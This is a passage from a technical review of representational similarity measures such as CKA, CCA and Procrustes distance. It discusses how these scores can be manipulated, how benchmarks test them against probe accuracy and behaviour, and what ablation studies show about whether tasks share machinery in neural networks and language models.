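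SVCCA lacks this protection because it first discards low-variance directions. Once the shift accounts for 99% of the copy's variance, SVCCA keeps only the shift, and its score in the earlier table falls to 0.05.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to solve a task in new ways by penalizing each one for resembling an earlier network. When the penalty used CKA, a network could satisfy it by keeping the old solution in a few directions and adding large, irrelevant activity in the others. They show that with k directions for the solution and P recorded rows, enough irrelevant activity lowers CKA to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is 0.05 for 25 directions and 10,000 rows. They remark that CCA would avoid this problem.

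A different penalty, on how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the old network's, produced networks that did work differently. On a task that required adding up one of two input streams, ordinary networks stored the running total in stable states, while the penalised ones used oscillations. So a low similarity score doesn't show whether a network uses a new mechanism or the old one buried under irrelevant activity.

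CCA can also be low between two networks that behave almost identically. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) covers classifiers and language models that compute probabilities from the dot products of a final activation vector with one weight vector per label. If two such models always assign identical probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, so CCA is 1. This need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models whose activations form the same clusters, one per label, but the second model assigns the clusters to different labels and rearranges the weight vectors to match. As the weight vectors grow longer, both models become nearly certain of the same answers,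 yet no linear map relates their activations, and mean CCA is low. They also found dissimilar activations among CIFAR-10 classifiers with similarly good performance, apparently for a similar reason.

### Ordinary training and unknown histories

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit linear CKA, and that some of their transformations may never arise in many applications. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed linear networks with one hidden layer and found that networks computing the same input-output function can have almost any table of similarities between inputs in that layer. They then retrained a nonlinear digit classifier so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

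This freedom disappears when the network must also withstand random noise in its weights. In the linear case, the solutions that cope best with such noise all share one table of similarities, which the training data determine. Requiring the network to withstand input noise or perform well on new data does not have this effect. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours similarly economical solutions. Yamins and Nayebi reach the compatible conclusion that, on hard tasks, two networks without spare units must match linearly at earlier layers if they do so at the final layer. Such networks have few spare directions in which activity could shift without changing behaviour. Neither analysis rules out the naturally dominant inputs described earlier, which arose in ordinary training of very large image classifiers.

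Unmanipulated language models also provide some evidence that CKA tracks behaviour. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used CKA to find the layers that a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) affects within one model. In 16 of 17 models, patching those layers (replacing their activations with ones from another run) changed the output more than patching the others. This support is weaker than it appears because swapping activations that hardly differ between two runs can hardly change the output, so some agreement is built into the test.

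A researcher who trained the network can usually rule out deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues urge most caution when the training procedure is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, as with downloaded pretrained models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that use CKA to judge whether one language model derives from another, where the history is unknown by definition. Someone hiding a copied model would also have a motive to lower the score. The paper recommends debiased CKA, which corrects for small-sample bias but not for a deliberate shift.

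Davari and colleagues advise using several measures together. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which studies whether models trained to forget information really lose it, uses both CKA and SVCCA, and the two scores follow similar patterns across layers. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of one formula, but both scores describe activations, not what the network depends on.

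### Two tasks in one network

None of these studies manipulated a score between two tasks in one network. The theorem applies to this case too, because it concerns any two matrices with paired rows. Suppose both tasks use the same stimuli and produce identical activations, except that the cue for task B shifts the activations for half of the stimuli far along one direction. CKA between the tasks will be low even though everything else about the layer is the same.

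The argument that such a shift is harmless partly carries over to two tasks in one network. Both tasks use the same next layer, so if its weights are at right angles to the shift, the shift doesn't affect that layer's output under either cue. In a Transformer, however, later layers also take the running total as input, so the shift would have to leave all of them unaffected. Many Transformers also rescale each activation vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. A large shift would then shrink every other signal in the vector, which could change the network's output.

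The retraining experiments apply least to the question of whether two tasks share machinery. They held the outputs roughly constant, but functional overlap depends on which parts of the network produce those outputs. A network can keep its accuracy while its internal machinery changes, in which case a changed CKA score could be correct. Davari and colleagues did not ablate the retrained networks to check whether their machinery had changed. One could add a target for the CKA between two tasks to the same objective, with a penalty for losing accuracy on either task, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

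A simpler change shows that such manipulation is possible. Braun and colleagues list several edits that leave a network's function exactly the same. One edit, for units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The unit's activations become 10 times as large, but the next layer receives the same signal.

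Consider a layer of 25 such units with equal variance and mutually uncorrelated responses. Unit 1 responds identically under tasks A and B, and the other 24 have response patterns under B that are uncorrelated with all the patterns under A. Linear CKA between the tasks is 1/25, or 0.04. After the edit to unit 1, its variance is 100 times that of the others, and CKA is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+24}\approx 0.998.$$

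CKA rises from near the bottom of its range to near the top, while mean CCA stays at 0.04. Both tasks produce the same outputs as before, and removing any unit damages each task exactly as much as it did, so the functional overlap that ablation measures has not changed.

The edit does change the effect of further training. By the earlier formula for a gradient step, training on B would now disturb A's output 100 times as much through unit 1, so the higher CKA may carry some information about interference.

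## Tests against behaviour and probe accuracy

Researchers can deliberately change a similarity score without changing what a network does, but most of the networks they compare have not been altered in this way. Several groups have tested whether, in ordinary trained networks, differences in score go along with differences in behaviour. They have nearly always compared two networks, or two layers, that receive the same inputs and perform the same task.

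### Scores as agreement between readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect some connection between these scores and probe accuracy. It shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks.

Take a layer's centred activations X and a list z of target values, one for each of the n inputs. A readout is a weighted sum of the units, $Xw$, that should resemble z. If large weights are costly, the best weights maximise

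$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw-\frac{1}{2}w^\top w,$$

which gives $w=\frac{1}{n}X^\top z$ and an output of $\frac{1}{n}Kz$, where K is the Gram matrix $XX^\top$. For a second activation matrix with Gram matrix L, the best readout of the same target outputs $\frac{1}{n}Lz$. The dot product of the two outputs is proportional to $z^\top KLz$. Now average over random targets whose entries are independent and have equal variance. The result is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(KL)=\langle K,L\rangle$, the numerator of linear CKA. Normalising by each layer's average agreement with itself gives the CKA score exactly.

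The same calculation gives CCA if the penalty is on the size of the output $Xw$ instead of the weights. The best readout is then the ordinary least-squares prediction of z. For two layers with the same number of units, the normalised average agreement is the mean squared canonical correlation.

An average over so many readouts may not reflect the one that a task uses. In the three-unit layer described earlier, tasks A and B share the strong pattern 10a, but A's answer is the weak pattern b and B's is the weak pattern c. With each target scaled to length 1, $z^\top KLz$ is 160,000 for target a. It is 0 for target b, because no unit carries b during task B, and 0 for target c, because no unit carries c during task A. The CKA of 0.9999 therefore comes entirely from target a, which neither task needs.

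The random targets are also unlike real tasks, which usually give similar inputs similar answers. With 1,000 inputs, each random target is a list of 1,000 unrelated numbers. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could fix the target in advance, and they give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all targets. The worst case is of limited use because a target with the same value for every input gives zero agreement between any two centred layers, so the minimum is never above zero.

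For two tasks in one network, it is better to use a fixed target, the correct answers to task A, and compare how well a readout recovers them under each task cue. This still fits separate weights to each activation matrix, and a next layer shared by both tasks may not be able to do the same.

Harvey and colleagues also showed that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised matrices is small, their readouts must agree closely on average. Close average agreement guarantees a small distance only when the difference between the Gram matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. This fits the earlier finding of Cloos and colleagues that a high Procrustes score required a high CKA, but not the other way round.

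### Changing seeds and deleting components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, were the first to grade similarity scores by how well they track linear probe accuracy. They wanted a score to be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and specific, ignoring changes that do not. They converted CKA and PWCCA to distances by subtracting each from 1, and tested them alongside Procrustes distance.

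The specificity test used BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units, and compared five pairs of copies trained from different random seeds. Layer 7 of one copy should be close to layer 7 of the other. According to PWCCA, they were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network, so the random seed affected PWCCA more than even large differences in depth did. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the other network closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance distinguished layers once they were four or five layers apart.

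To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues compared a layer with a reduced copy of itself. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the remaining activations. The probe was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the layer and its reduced copy exceeded the usual distance between two networks with different seeds.

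| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Deleting 97% of 768 components leaves about 23. Ding and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, that CKA misses changes in all but the top 10 components. This happens because CKA weights components by variance, as discussed earlier.

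These two tests assume that a change of seed does not matter, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore built a more general test. They collected many representations, took the most accurate one as the reference, and measured how far each of the others was from it and how much their accuracy differed. They reported the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. A high correlation means that representations further from the reference also tend to differ more from it in accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations for language models.

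| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Whole model, misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
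| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Whole model, antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Whole model, numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance came first or second in every row, while CKA and PWCCA each came first in some rows and last in others. Its average score was 0.580, slightly higher than CKA's 0.557 and PWCCA's 0.544. CKA and Procrustes distance scored about the same in image classifiers, where PWCCA could not be computed because the layers had more units than there were images.

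The high correlations all come from sets in which the layer varied or the researchers deleted components. Depth strongly affects probe accuracy, so any score that rises steadily with the distance between layers will do well in the first two rows. When only the seeds varied, the correlations fell to about 0.5 and then to 0.25 or less. In image classifiers trained with different seeds and tested on corrupted photographs, they were 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. Comparing one layer under two task cues also holds depth constant, so these weaker results may be the better guide to how the scores perform in that comparison.

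The fourth row covers 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Differences in their activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted those failures, and the differences measured by PWCCA predicted them best. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that counted against PWCCA in the specificity test therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

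Ding and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why Procrustes distance performs well. Suppose two representations have the same principal directions and response patterns but different singular values. The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the singular values. CCA detects no difference and CKA responds mainly to the largest values, so Procrustes distance falls between the two.

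### Later benchmarks

The most extensive test so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures across 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests check whether a measure's scores track differences in behaviour between networks that vary only in their training seed. One compares the networks' accuracy and the other compares their individual predictions.

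In three tests, the researchers train groups of networks differently and check whether networks score as more similar within a group than between groups. In one, the groups learn from labels randomized to different degrees. In another, the training data contains artificial shortcuts that reveal the correct answer with varying reliability, so some groups learn to depend on the shortcut and others do not. In the third, the groups differ in how heavily the researchers alter the training data. The sixth test checks whether similarity between the layers of one network falls as the layers get further apart.

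The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The first two rows and the last row are correlations. The other three rows show how well the score separated the groups, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
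| Prediction difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.21 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. Although CKA ranked first for language, its correlation with the difference in accuracy was close to zero (−0.06) for BERT.

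The shortcut test comes closest to the question of shared machinery because it compares networks that reach the same answers from different evidence. For ResNet-18, CKA and Procrustes distance separated the groups perfectly. For BERT, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64, so researchers cannot assume they can tell from a similarity score whether two language tasks depend on the same cues. Klabunde and colleagues caution that they could not fully control what their networks learned. Apart from the test on layers, which examines one network on one task, they compare separate networks and use only the last hidden layer.

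Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared eight measures on 19 vision models and 20 image datasets. They trained a linear classifier for each model, mainly on the layer before the output, and compared the classifiers' predictions in several ways, including which images each one got wrong and which classes it confused. They then correlated similarity of activations with similarity of behaviour across pairs of models. The correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for representational similarity analysis, 0.30 for linear predictivity (how well a regression on one model's units predicts the other's) and 0.22 for CCA.

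The models included untrained versions of several networks, which probably raised the best figures. Every behavioural measure clearly separated trained from untrained networks, while differences in architecture, such as between convolutional networks and Transformers, hardly affected behaviour. A score that only separated trained from untrained networks would therefore agree fairly well with behaviour, and Procrustes distance separated them very clearly. The gap between its average scores for the two kinds of pair was 3.73 times their typical spread, compared with 0.57 for CCA. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at such coarse distinctions rather than subtler ones, such as different seeds.

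Their measure of behaviour also depends on a new classifier that reads the activations, not on the network's own later layers. The classifier shows what a linear readout can extract, which Harvey and colleagues say is close to what CKA measures by construction. The difference matters because *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, which used ablation, found that similarity metrics follow linear decodability more closely than the network's own performance.

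In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small Transformers of various sizes, from different starting weights, on an artificial language with a hierarchical structure. They tested the models throughout training, including on kinds of sentence systematically excluded from the training data. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the result depended on which internal representations the researchers compared.

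### Why the rankings disagree

The ranking of similarity scores depends on the benchmark. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test of matching layers between networks trained from different starting weights. In ResNet-18, CKA picked the corresponding layer 96% of the time, Procrustes distance 19% and PWCCA 12.5%. The same scores ranked in nearly the reverse order at predicting how well copies of BERT would do on misleading sentences. Layer matching treats all differences between seeds as noise, so it favours a score that ignores them. Predicting which copies will fail requires a score that responds to some of those differences.

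Results also depend on architecture. In a vision transformer, CKA's success at layer matching fell to 35%, with Procrustes distance at 18% and PWCCA at 8%. Preprocessing can have an equally large effect. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether both matrices are first scaled to the same overall size. For BERT networks trained on random labels, the unscaled version separated the groups with a score of 0.86, while the scaled version scored 0.49. Memorising random labels may therefore have changed the size of the activations as well as their arrangement. Linear CKA always discards overall size, so it could not have detected a change in size.

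Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour, because two networks can each be right 90% of the time and make entirely different mistakes. In the ReSi results for BERT, CKA was almost uncorrelated with differences in accuracy (−0.06) but moderately correlated with differences in predictions (0.48). Bo and colleagues compared predictions image by image and error by error, which may partly explain why their correlations were higher.

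Two tasks may have no shared list of errors to compare, for example if one outputs a colour and the other a shape. A test like that of Ding and colleagues would then have to replace the difference in accuracy with a measure of dependence, such as how much removing what one task relies on reduces performance on the other. It would also need many task pairs, since a correlation cannot be calculated from one. None of these benchmarks ran such a test.

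### The same function with different representations

Even a perfect measure of similarity between activations could not always show how similar two functions are. Braun and colleagues proved that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the same function is compatible with almost any table of similarities between the inputs' hidden activations. One reason is that the output weights can undo any invertible linear map of those activations. CCA ignores such maps, but its scores can still differ between networks that compute the same function. When the inputs contain information that the task does not need, the hidden layer may also carry some of it, as long as the output weights cancel its effect. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore carry different irrelevant patterns, which lowers their canonical correlations.

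Braun and colleagues also ran simulations in which networks drifted randomly through the set of weights that solve a task perfectly. They repeatedly compared the hidden layers of pairs of networks that computed the same function and pairs that computed different ones. With representational similarity analysis, the scores for unconstrained networks fluctuated unpredictably in both kinds of pair. The scores held steady when the networks had the smallest possible weights, or the smallest possible activations and output weights. But those two conditions lead to different tables of similarities, so a network of one type did not fully match a network of the other type even when both computed the same function. With linear predictivity, pairs that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average, and the type of solution affected scores more than whether the functions matched.

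An early layer's similarity scores can also stay high when the network's function changes entirely in later layers. This is common when one network performs two tasks, because many multi-task networks share their early layers and give each task its own output layer. If both tasks receive the same inputs and no task cue reaches the shared layer, its activations are identical for the two tasks, so CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA are all 1, even in an untrained network. The tasks may still depend on different units. If task A's output layer uses only unit 1 and task B's uses only unit 2, removing either unit harms just one task. In such a network, a score can be informative only if the researcher compares different inputs, or layers after the tasks diverge.

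These results describe which solutions are possible, but ordinary training reaches only some of them. Braun and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights, which would explain why separately trained networks often look alike. They recommend that researchers justify this assumption in each case.

### Whether a high score is enough

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that similar representations guarantee similar function, although similar function does not require similar representations. They define both terms by information. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input X are functionally similar for a task Y if neither contains information about Y that the other lacks:

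$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0.$$

Here $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ gives about $Y$ when $Z_1$ is known. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input $X$ in place of $Y$. If the input fully determines the correct answer, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The converse fails because two networks can keep everything the task needs but discard different irrelevant details. A corresponding result also holds for information that a limited predictor, such as a linear one, can extract.

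The two researchers tested the idea on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer explained by the best map from the other, using the lower value of the two directions. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, and divided the accuracy of the combined network by that of the intact one. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1, but many pairs with low representational similarity had high ratios too. In fully connected networks, CKA agreed closely with their measure of representational similarity when the map was limited to a rotation and uniform scaling ($R^2$ = 0.94). The agreement was weaker for SVCCA (0.65).

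The guarantee holds only when the match is perfect, so it is consistent with the finding that CKA can stay high while probe accuracy falls from 80% to 63%. A score based on variance can be very close to 1 even when the information that matters is missing. Comparing a layer with a copy that keeps 90% of its variance gives a representational similarity of 0.90 by their measure, whatever the missing 10% contained. CKA can be even higher. If the copy keeps 20 equally strong directions that hold 90% of the variance, and the other 10% was spread evenly over 748 directions, linear CKA between the layer and its copy is 0.9998. In the three-unit example, their measure gives about 0.98 for the two tasks, yet a probe for A's answer on B's activations could do no better than chance.

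Almudévar and Ortega compared layers of ordinary trained classifiers, with no components deleted. The classes usually account for much of the variance in such layers, so a nearly perfect match is likely to preserve them. High similarity is therefore good evidence of shared information when the relevant directions also have large variance. They call CKA only an empirical proxy for their measure, and they did not test Transformers or language models.

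Stitching can make two layers look more alike than they are, so the evidence that similar function does not require similar representations also needs some care. Balogh and Jelasity trained stitching layers to maximise accuracy, which is the usual method, and compared layers within a single network. A layer should match itself best, but it did so only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a vision transformer. They concluded that the stitching layer often produces activations that are unlike any the later layers normally receive but still lead to correct answers. When the stitching layer was trained to reproduce the target activations directly, each layer always matched itself best. This effect may explain the high ratios of some pairs that Almudévar and Ortega counted as functionally similar, although the argument about irrelevant details does not depend on those pairs.

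When two tasks share a network, the definitions can be applied to one layer recorded under each task's cue with the same stimuli. Functional similarity then means that the same information is available under both cues, possibly through different units. The four-unit example from earlier has perfect functional similarity without any functional overlap. A perfect score therefore guarantees functional similarity but not functional overlap.

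A stitching layer hides this difference because it can move information from one set of units to another before the later layers receive it. For two tasks in one network, the stricter test is to train a probe on the activations under one cue and apply it, without retraining, to the activations under the other. If the probe still works, the two tasks encode some information along the same directions, but this does not show whether the network uses those directions for either task.

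## Tests against ablation

Most of the benchmarks described so far judge similarity scores by probe accuracy, which measures what a researcher can decode from a layer, but functional overlap depends on what the rest of the network uses from that layer. Ablation is the stricter test because the researcher removes part of the layer's activity and the later layers then produce the answer.

### What a probe can read and what the network uses

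Suppose a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the activations $x$. A researcher removes all variation along one direction $v$, of length 1, by replacing $x$ with $x - vv^\top(x-\mu_A)$, where $\mu_A$ is the layer's mean activation on task A. Averaged over task A's inputs, the squared change in the unit's output is

$$(w^\top v)^2 \cdot v^\top C_A\, v .$$

The first factor is how strongly the network's weights respond to $v$, and the second is the variance along $v$ during task A, computed from $C_A$, the covariance matrix used for feature-space overlap. CKA, the CCA scores and Procrustes distance depend only on activations, so they omit the first factor. A probe also omits it, because it learns its own weights.

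In the three-unit layer described earlier, the second factor is 100 times as large for the shared unit as for unit 2. But the shared unit's first factor is zero, so only removing unit 2 harms task A.

Prince et al. (2024), in *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, criticise representational similarity analysis on similar grounds. They propose writing an explicit model of how a system reads out information and testing that model by perturbing the system.

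The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces a unit's activity. Setting a unit to zero removes both its variation and its constant level, while setting it to its mean on the task removes only the variation. In the earlier example, a cue holds unit 2 at 5 throughout task A and at 0 throughout task B. Replacing unit 2 with its task-A mean changes nothing, but replacing it with zero, or with the mean over both tasks (2.5), silences the next-layer unit that depends on it. CKA and the CCA scores ignore constant levels, so replacement with the task's own mean is the fairer test of those scores. Zero ablation also detects dependence on the constant level, but it can push later layers into states that don't occur in normal use.

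### Scores compared with damage

In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) ablated groups of units that they expected to carry information. They measured the resulting changes in the network's performance and in linear decodability, which a linear probe estimates, and tested how well each similarity score captured those changes.

Every score the researchers tested was more sensitive to decodability than to performance. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, which use a penalty to limit the influence of low-variance directions, but their lead shrank when the scores were judged by performance. Some of CKA's advantage in probe benchmarks may therefore come from judging scores by decodability. This fits the proof by Harvey and colleagues that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear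 readouts from two layers. A linear probe is such a readout, but the network's later layers need not use the representation linearly.

A simple calculation shows how a score can miss the damage. Suppose the units of a layer have uncorrelated responses, and let $\lambda_i$ be the squared length of unit i's centred list of responses. Silence some of the units and compare the intact layer with the damaged one. Linear CKA is

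$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}},$$

and Procrustes distance is the square root of the sum of $\lambda_i$ over the silenced units. Both depend only on how much the silenced units varied. In a layer of 100 units with equal variance, silencing any ten gives a CKA of 0.95. If the network takes its answer from ten particular units, silencing those ten ruins its performance and silencing ten others does no harm, but the score is 0.95 in both cases. CKA can follow the damage only to the extent that the network relies on its high-variance units.

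Hayne and colleagues tested whether scores track the effect of damage to a network. Comparing two tasks in an undamaged network is harder, because their activations can differ without any loss of information. If a score tracks damage poorly, there is little reason to trust it to show whether two tasks share machinery.

### High CKA and a low flip rate

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, combined CKA with ablation in language models, but they compared different models rather than two tasks within one model. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, truthfulness and common sense to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For 14 of the models, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, using the activations at the last token of each problem.

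The models had more similar representations on problems that most of them got wrong. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA was much higher in the earlier layers, before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, than in the later ones (0.875 compared with 0.274).

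The small sample makes these figures hard to interpret. With 200 problems and 2,000 units per layer, Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives an expected CKA of 0.91 for unrelated random data. The chance level is lower for trained models, but a gap of 0.067 could still come from a difference in effective dimensions between hard and easy problems. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang attribute the higher untrained score to shared architecture, but small-sample bias could also produce it. A nearest-neighbour score was also higher on hard problems (0.645 compared with 0.584), so the main finding does not rest on CKA alone.

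Usama and Chang trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models share only a little information about correctness that a probe can detect. They then ablated the directions that best predicted correctness and measured the flip rate, the share of predictions that changed.

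The flip rate was 1.5% on the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If all 14 took part, the test covered 70 predictions, and 1.5% is about one changed answer. When Usama and Chang repeated the test on the 224 problems that at least ten models solved, the flip rate was 5.5%, ranging from 3.0% to 7.0% across eight models. We would need the flip rate after removing the same number of random directions to know whether 5.5% is more than incidental damage.

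These low rates show that the models make little use of those directions when they answer. The experiment does not support Usama and Chang's broader conclusion that most of the similarity between the models plays no causal part in their answers. The directions they removed predict whether a model will be right, and a model does not need that information to work out an answer. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the highest variance, which the ablation did not target.

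Other ablations had much larger effects. Usama and Chang zeroed single attention heads in six of the models, testing each model on 30 problems it had solved. Zeroing the most influential head changed 20% to 63% of answers, depending on the model. They attribute the effect to the heads' general importance rather than to any role in representing correctness.

### Damage across 2,070 pairs of tasks

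A score that measures functional overlap must predict how much removing one task's machinery harms another task. Han and colleagues made the largest set of such measurements by ablating neurons for every ordered pair of their 46 tasks, 2,070 in all. On average, the loss was about ten times as large when the two tasks belonged to the same domain as when they did not, but the domains differed widely.

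| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy loss on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Social reasoning tasks share much less machinery with each other than formal ones do. Disabling the neurons for one social task harmed other social tasks only about twice as much as disabling physical reasoning neurons harmed tasks outside physical reasoning. A useful score would have to reflect these differences in degree as well as the broad division into domains.

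The result did not depend much on the details of the method. Han and colleagues obtained similar losses whether they set the neurons to zero or to their mean, and the pattern persisted when they selected anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of neurons. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons were also common in early ones. The four-unit example has the same arrangement, which a score that ignores rotation cannot detect.

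Counting shared neurons correctly ranked same-domain task pairs above different-domain pairs but understated the difference between them. Neuron overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. That is a fourfold difference, compared with a tenfold difference in ablation damage.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so a score that reflected only subject matter might still separate the domains. Han and colleagues found that neuron overlap carried information beyond prompt similarity. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that failed the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. Researchers should apply the same controls to a similarity score before crediting it with detecting shared machinery.

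### Shared components without shared function

In Li and Subramani's experiments, overlap between circuits broadly predicted the damage from ablation. Whole-component circuits overlapped heavily and had small specificity gaps. Circuits built from single neurons had specificity gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 percentage points with the two methods of finding circuits, and they hardly overlapped, except for two tasks from the same benchmark.

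For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani divided the components in the whole-component circuits into those in both circuits, those only in the first task's circuit and those only in the second's, and removed each set separately. Removing the shared set did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in one task's circuit mostly harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For addition, however, removing these components removed 95% of accuracy on addition itself and 25% on the other tasks. A component that appears in only one of two circuits is therefore not necessarily specific to that circuit's task.

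The shared components may also be weak evidence of a link between any particular pair of tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attended to the token that begins every text. Li and Subramani cite earlier work in which two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, a result taken as a sign of a shared algorithm. They point out that a shared component may be one that every task needs. A test for a link between tasks A and B should therefore compare the damage to A from removing B's circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of unrelated tasks and from removing random components.

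One weakness of neuron-level circuits is that they vary from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. On one task, identifying which of two named people receives an object, removing the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. If removing a task's own neurons doesn't harm that task, a lack of damage to other tasks can't show whether the tasks use separate machinery.

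Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested how far one task's circuit can support another. They described a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry information between components, and found circuits for ten linguistic and arithmetic tasks in five language models. Each input had a corrupted counterpart with a different correct answer. To test B's circuit on task A, they ran the model on A's normal input, but replaced the signal on every edge outside B's circuit with the signal from the corrupted input. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct answer over the corrupted one. The faithfulness of B's circuit for task A is the average over inputs of

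$$F(A,B)=\frac{m(\text{only B's edges intact})-m(\text{corrupted input})}{m(\text{normal input})-m(\text{corrupted input})}.$$

A value of 1 means that B's circuit fully preserves the model's behaviour on A, and 0 means that it preserves none of it.

Circuits for the same calculation written in digits and in words overlapped relatively strongly, but circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out did not, so the overlap depended more on the task than on the wording of the input. Linguistic and arithmetic circuits were largely separate, and neither kind performed well on the other's tasks. This held even for two parsing tasks designed to be alike, one on sentences and one on arithmetic expressions.

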